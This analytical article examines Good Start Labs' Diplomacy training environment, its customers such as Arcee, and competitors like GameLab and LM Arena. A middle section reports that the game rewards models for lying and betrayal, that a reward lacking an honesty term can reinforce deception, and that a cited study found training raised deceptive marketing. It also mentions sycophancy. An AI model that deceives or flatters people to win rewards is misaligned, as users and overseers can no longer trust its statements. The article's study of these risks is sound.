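Surge AI has a commercial interest in Corecraft's results, just as Good Start Labs has in its own. The study trained only one model, and it gives the spread between test runs only for Toolathlon. Repeated tests of one trained model don't show whether a second training run would turn out as well.

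Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment, and they suspect that simplified or contrived tasks teach tricks that work only in those tasks. If they are right, that counts against Diplomacy, a game about the First World War that has little in common with help desk work. But they did not train on a simpler version of Corecraft for comparison, and they list that experiment as future work. Good Start Labs' results, if they hold up, would be evidence against their view. The two companies could test their disagreement by training the same model for the same number of hours, once on Diplomacy and once on Corecraft, and comparing the results on Toolathlon.

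For a buyer who wants a better customer support model, the case for Corecraft is currently stronger than the case for Diplomacy. Corecraft has published results from before and after training, and its tasks resemble the job. Diplomacy would need to offer something that a simulated office does not, and the obvious candidate is negotiation against opponents who may be lying.

### Whether a game of betrayal teaches deception

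In its funding announcement, Every argued that AI Diplomacy is an ideal source of training data on alignment and deception because the game calls for models to "lie, cheat, and betray each other".

This argument is reasonable for research on deception. When a model's diary contradicts its promises, researchers have an example of a deliberate lie, which is hard to find in ordinary text. They could use thousands of such examples to train software that detects lies.

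The December training aimed to make the model succeed at the game, and its reward had no term for honesty. A message earned 0.02 whether it was true or false. But if a false promise helped France take a centre, the capture earned at least 1.0, and GRPO made the choices in that game more likely, including the lie.

Two features of the run may have made lying more attractive than it is among people. Games ended after ten phases, so a player betrayed near the end had little time to retaliate. And unlike human players, who remember who cheated them, the opponents did not learn from earlier games, so a lie that worked against Grok 4 Fast once could work again.

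France could still have made most of its gains honestly. Taking Spain and Portugal requires no deceit, and the average of 4.87 centres leaves little territory that France would have needed to gain by betrayal. Earlier games give mixed hints about how much lying helps. On the podcast, Every's Dan Shipper said that Claude kept losing "because it was too honest". If so, training a model to win would push it away from honesty. But Gemini 2.5 Pro won mostly through competent play.

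An experiment outside Diplomacy gives more reason for concern. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small language models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Like the Diplomacy run, the training rewarded success but not honesty. In the sales test, training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, and real customers may be harder to fool.

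In the February article, Duffy wrote of the behaviours that games reward: "When you get good at those behaviors, they show up elsewhere." If planning and persuasion carry over from Diplomacy to customer support, deception might too, and the company needs evidence that it does not. A model may be able to learn, as people do, to lie in a game where everyone expects it without lying to customers.

Duffy's proposal on the podcast, to compare messages with orders and reinforce honest play, would address the cause of the problem, but it would not be simple to implement. A penalty for broken promises would also punish a model that broke one only by botching its orders. A model could avoid the penalty by never promising anything definite, and if each message earned a bonus, it might learn to send many friendly remarks that commit it to nothing. The reward would have to favour clear promises that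 the model keeps.

Measuring the effect of the existing run would be easier. Anyone with enough computing power can load Qwen3-235B with and without the Diplomacy add-on and give both versions the same honesty tests, in the game and in customer support. The technical summary reports no such test.

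## Customers and competitors in 2026

Good Start Labs sells training environments and game data to AI developers. Duffy has named one developer that trains on its Diplomacy environment, the US company Arcee. Several larger organisations now also use games or human votes to test models.

### Environments and data

With a training environment, a developer can connect its own model to the game, generate as many new games as it likes, and change the rules.

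Data are records of past games. A Diplomacy record can include every message, diary entry and order, and a Bad Cards record can show which answer the judge preferred. A developer can use these records to train a model to imitate good play or predict people's choices. But a record can't show what would have happened if a player had acted differently, so it is less useful for reinforcement learning.

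Duffy told Every's podcast in October 2025 that the company's products start with evaluation, with training on the same game to follow.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because Good Start Labs ranks models on a game and also sells training on it. If a customer trains a model on Diplomacy, the model should rise in Diplomacy Arena even if it gets no better at anything else. Readers of the leaderboard would need to know which models had been trained on the game.

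He described games as a complement to environments built for one narrow job. As evidence, he cited a doctoral researcher at Rice University who was working with the company and had found that vision models trained on games got better at maths than those trained on maths. One of the games was Snake, and the researcher had encouraged the model to treat the board as a grid of coordinates and calculate the distance to the reward. That is already a maths exercise, so the result is weaker evidence for games than it first appears.

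Good Start Labs' prices and revenue do not seem to be public. The company also invites sponsors, games and platforms to work with it, so it may have other sources of income.

### Named customers and "major labs"

According to Inovia, Duffy and Marques had "started working with major labs" by August 2025. Duffy said on the podcast that his company had worked with OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere to evaluate how well their models played Diplomacy, and had tested GPT-5 with OpenAI shortly before its release.

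He did not say whether either company paid. Both had donated computing credits for the harness paper, so these may have been research collaborations rather than sales. Every's reviews of new models may also have helped Duffy get early access to GPT-5. In its October 2025 announcement, Every told readers to expect "partnerships with big labs" soon, which suggests the larger deals were still to come.

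Arcee is the clearest example of a developer using the company's work to train models. In February 2026 Duffy wrote that Arcee "is using our Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models", including the largest, Trinity Large. He did not say how many games the models played, what share of their training the games made up, or whether Arcee paid.

Arcee's account of the early training doesn't mention Diplomacy. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. It first learned to predict text from 17 trillion tokens, which another company, DatologyAI, selected and partly generated. The chapters on the model's design and this first stage don't mention Good Start Labs either, but that doesn't count against Duffy's statement, because developers normally use game environments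 in post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, which covers the version built for reasoning, describes that stage as "agentic RL", meaning reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. NVIDIA, whose chips and software Arcee used, describes the training similarly. Diplomacy would fit these descriptions, but coding or office work would too, so Duffy's article remains the main evidence that Arcee used the game.

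Anyone can download Arcee's Trinity models and the code for AI Diplomacy, so outsiders could look for indirect evidence. If Trinity Large played much better than other models of similar general ability, training on the game would be a likely explanation. Codesota's June 2026 table doesn't help, because the only Arcee model in it is the much smaller AFM-4.5B, which came last.

### The market for training data

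Duffy made a broader case for his line of business in *The Market for Making AI Better* (April 2026). He argued that AI developers will pay well for data they cannot find on the open web, and that ordinary companies may already own some. A data supplier had emailed a friend of his to ask how many Dropbox files the friend's company stored and how many support tickets it had handled. The supplier offered to pay according to the amount.

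For financial evidence, Duffy cited quarterly filings from Reddit, Shutterstock and News Corp. He wrote that the companies make "hundreds of millions a year" from licensing data to AI developers, with contracts growing about 20% annually. It is unclear whether he meant each company or all three combined. His chart shows Shutterstock and Reddit earning the most.

Either way, the figures show demand for large archives of human writing and pictures. They are weak evidence of what a developer would pay for Diplomacy games, in which language models write all the messages. Bad Cards is closer to Reddit's business because its value comes from people's choices.

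Duffy's other main example was a small model trained on fewer than 2,000 examples from lawyers, bankers and consultants. He wrote that it beat all but the best frontier models at corporate legal work, and he credited the chart of results to the company AppliedCompute. The developers started from an open model, so after training they only had to pay to run it.

If the result holds up, it shows that a small amount of expert data can help a lot. It is an awkward example for a games company, though, because the model got better at legal work after practising on examples from lawyers, among others. Good Start Labs needs to convince customers that practice at Diplomacy or *1830* will help with a different job. A law firm reading the column might reasonably decide to pay lawyers to write examples instead.

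Duffy acknowledges the opposing view that larger general models will beat specialised ones, and that scale and computing power matter more than careful selection of data. A specialised model improves on the model it started from, but developers keep releasing better general models. If next year's general model does legal work better without the 2,000 examples than the specialised model does with them, the advantage they gave will have lasted only a year. A customer using a general model also doesn't have to maintain a separate model for each task.

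Duffy replies that the success of the data companies shows the market making "a more nuanced bet". But much of the demand comes from the developers of the largest models, who buy specialised data to improve their general models, so their spending is compatible with general models winning. Good Start Labs could sell to these developers even if small specialised models fail. The greater danger for the company is that the developers learn to make equally good environments themselves.

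Duffy has a commercial interest in the argument. In the same column, he describes himself as the founder of a company that "sells data and environments to AI companies". His publisher, Every, owns part of that company.

He also mentions the risk of data theft. Hackers had just stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, a fast-growing supplier of training data, and competitors such as Turing and Handshake were trying to take its place. Such a theft can expose private information and destroy the exclusivity that buyers pay for. Good Start Labs would face the same problem if its Bad Cards data were stolen, but less so with Diplomacy, since a customer can always generate new games.

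### Competitors in games and human votes

The most direct competitor is GameLab, a division of Arkadium, which has made casual games for 25 years. Arkadium launched GameLab in 2026 to sell human play data, training environments and model tests. According to GamesBeat's *Arkadium launches GameLab to make AI ready for the real world*, Arkadium has 22 million monthly players, more than 100 games and records of 150 billion human decisions. Good Start Labs had reported hundreds of thousands of rounds of Bad Cards with its agents.

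Arkadium also owns its games, whereas Good Start Labs depends on a partner for Bad Cards and would lose its main source of human players if the partnership ended. GameLab will design a new game around a customer's research question, with rules that draw out the behaviour the researchers want to study.

GameLab's data could help developers in ways that games between models cannot. GameLab sorts people into more than 50 player types, such as aggressive and cautious. A developer could train a model to imitate each type, then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's play. GameLab's *RL Environments* describes a similar progression from human examples to reinforcement learning and then self-play, in which a model trains against itself.

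GameLab's public leaderboards include an average human score, unlike Diplomacy Arena's published scores. GameLab's first three games were the block puzzle Block Champ, a daily crossword and gin rummy. In Block Champ, Grok averaged 165 points and people averaged 1,379, GamesBeat reported. In gin rummy, ChatGPT scored about 900 points, compared with about 1,300 for the average person. ChatGPT's reasoning for one game cost $2.27.

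These gaps are hard to interpret. The best human score in Block Champ was 707,000, so a few experts may raise the average far above what a typical player achieves. If one game in a thousand reached that score, those games alone would add about 700 points to the average. Human players have also chosen Block Champ and often practiced it, while a model may be new to it. The harness may also be at fault, as it was in the first version of AI Diplomacy.

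Arkadium's chief executive, Kenny Rosenblatt, makes much the same claim as Duffy, that training on games makes models better at other tasks. He told GamesBeat that open models became better at finance, coding and maths after GameLab trained them, but the article includes no scores. Arkadium says it has agreements with leading AI labs but doesn't name the labs.

Good Start Labs has been more open than GameLab. It has published a paper with code and data, put a trained model online, and named Arcee as a user. Diplomacy tests negotiation and deception, which none of GameLab's first three games requires. A developer would learn more from Diplomacy about whether its model keeps promises, and more from GameLab about how ordinary people solve puzzles.

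Arkadium has been better at getting attention. Rosenblatt took a beating on stage at the GamesBeat Next conference in a wrestling-themed stunt about testing AI reasoning (Takahashi, *Using WWE to evaluate how good AI models are at human reasoning*, 30 November 2026).

LM Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, also relies on people's votes. In February 2026 Duffy wrote that it had just raised $150 million, about 40 times as much as Good Start Labs raised in 2025. He cited the investment as evidence that tests need a steady supply of fresh human judgements.

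LM Arena can cover almost any subject because people bring their own questions. Its weakness is that people may vote for a reply that flatters or agrees with them. According to AI Engineer's biography, Duffy blames this kind of feedback for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Players win Diplomacy on the board, so a pleasant message helps a player only if it changes what another player does. Bad Cards has the same weakness as LM Arena, though pleasing the judge is the point of a joke.

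Google's Kaggle Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models. It has far greater resources than Good Start Labs, but Google also develops Gemini, one of the contestants. Good Start Labs does not sell a competing model, though it has reasons to please model developers because it wants them as customers.

Playgama, a games company, tests a different skill, which is building games. Its index ranks models by how long people play their games, players' likes and each model's share of new games, as Feld (2026) reported in October in *Playgama launches AI Game Index to rank coding agents*. This could matter to Good Start Labs because a model that can build an enjoyable game may also be able to build a training environment. If environments become cheap to make, real players and evidence that skills learned in games transfer to other tasks will be worth more than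 the software. GameLab has a large lead in players.

### The company since February 2026

When Duffy described the business in October 2025, he put evaluation first, but in April 2026 he mentioned only data and environments. The company also published its experiment on *1830* after it had apparently stopped adding new models to its leaderboards. This looks like a shift from ranking models towards training them, although the company may also be testing newer models privately for customers.

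There seems to be no public record of a second funding round, another major game partner or a named training customer after Arcee. Inovia still lists Good Start Labs as an active investment. AI Engineer's biography of Duffy lists one conference talk, from 2025.

In March 2026 Good Start Labs was hiring, and its three public GitHub repositories included a copy of OpenTinker, software for running reinforcement learning as a service. This may be because the company wants to train models for its customers as well as supply the games, or its engineers may just have been trying out the code.
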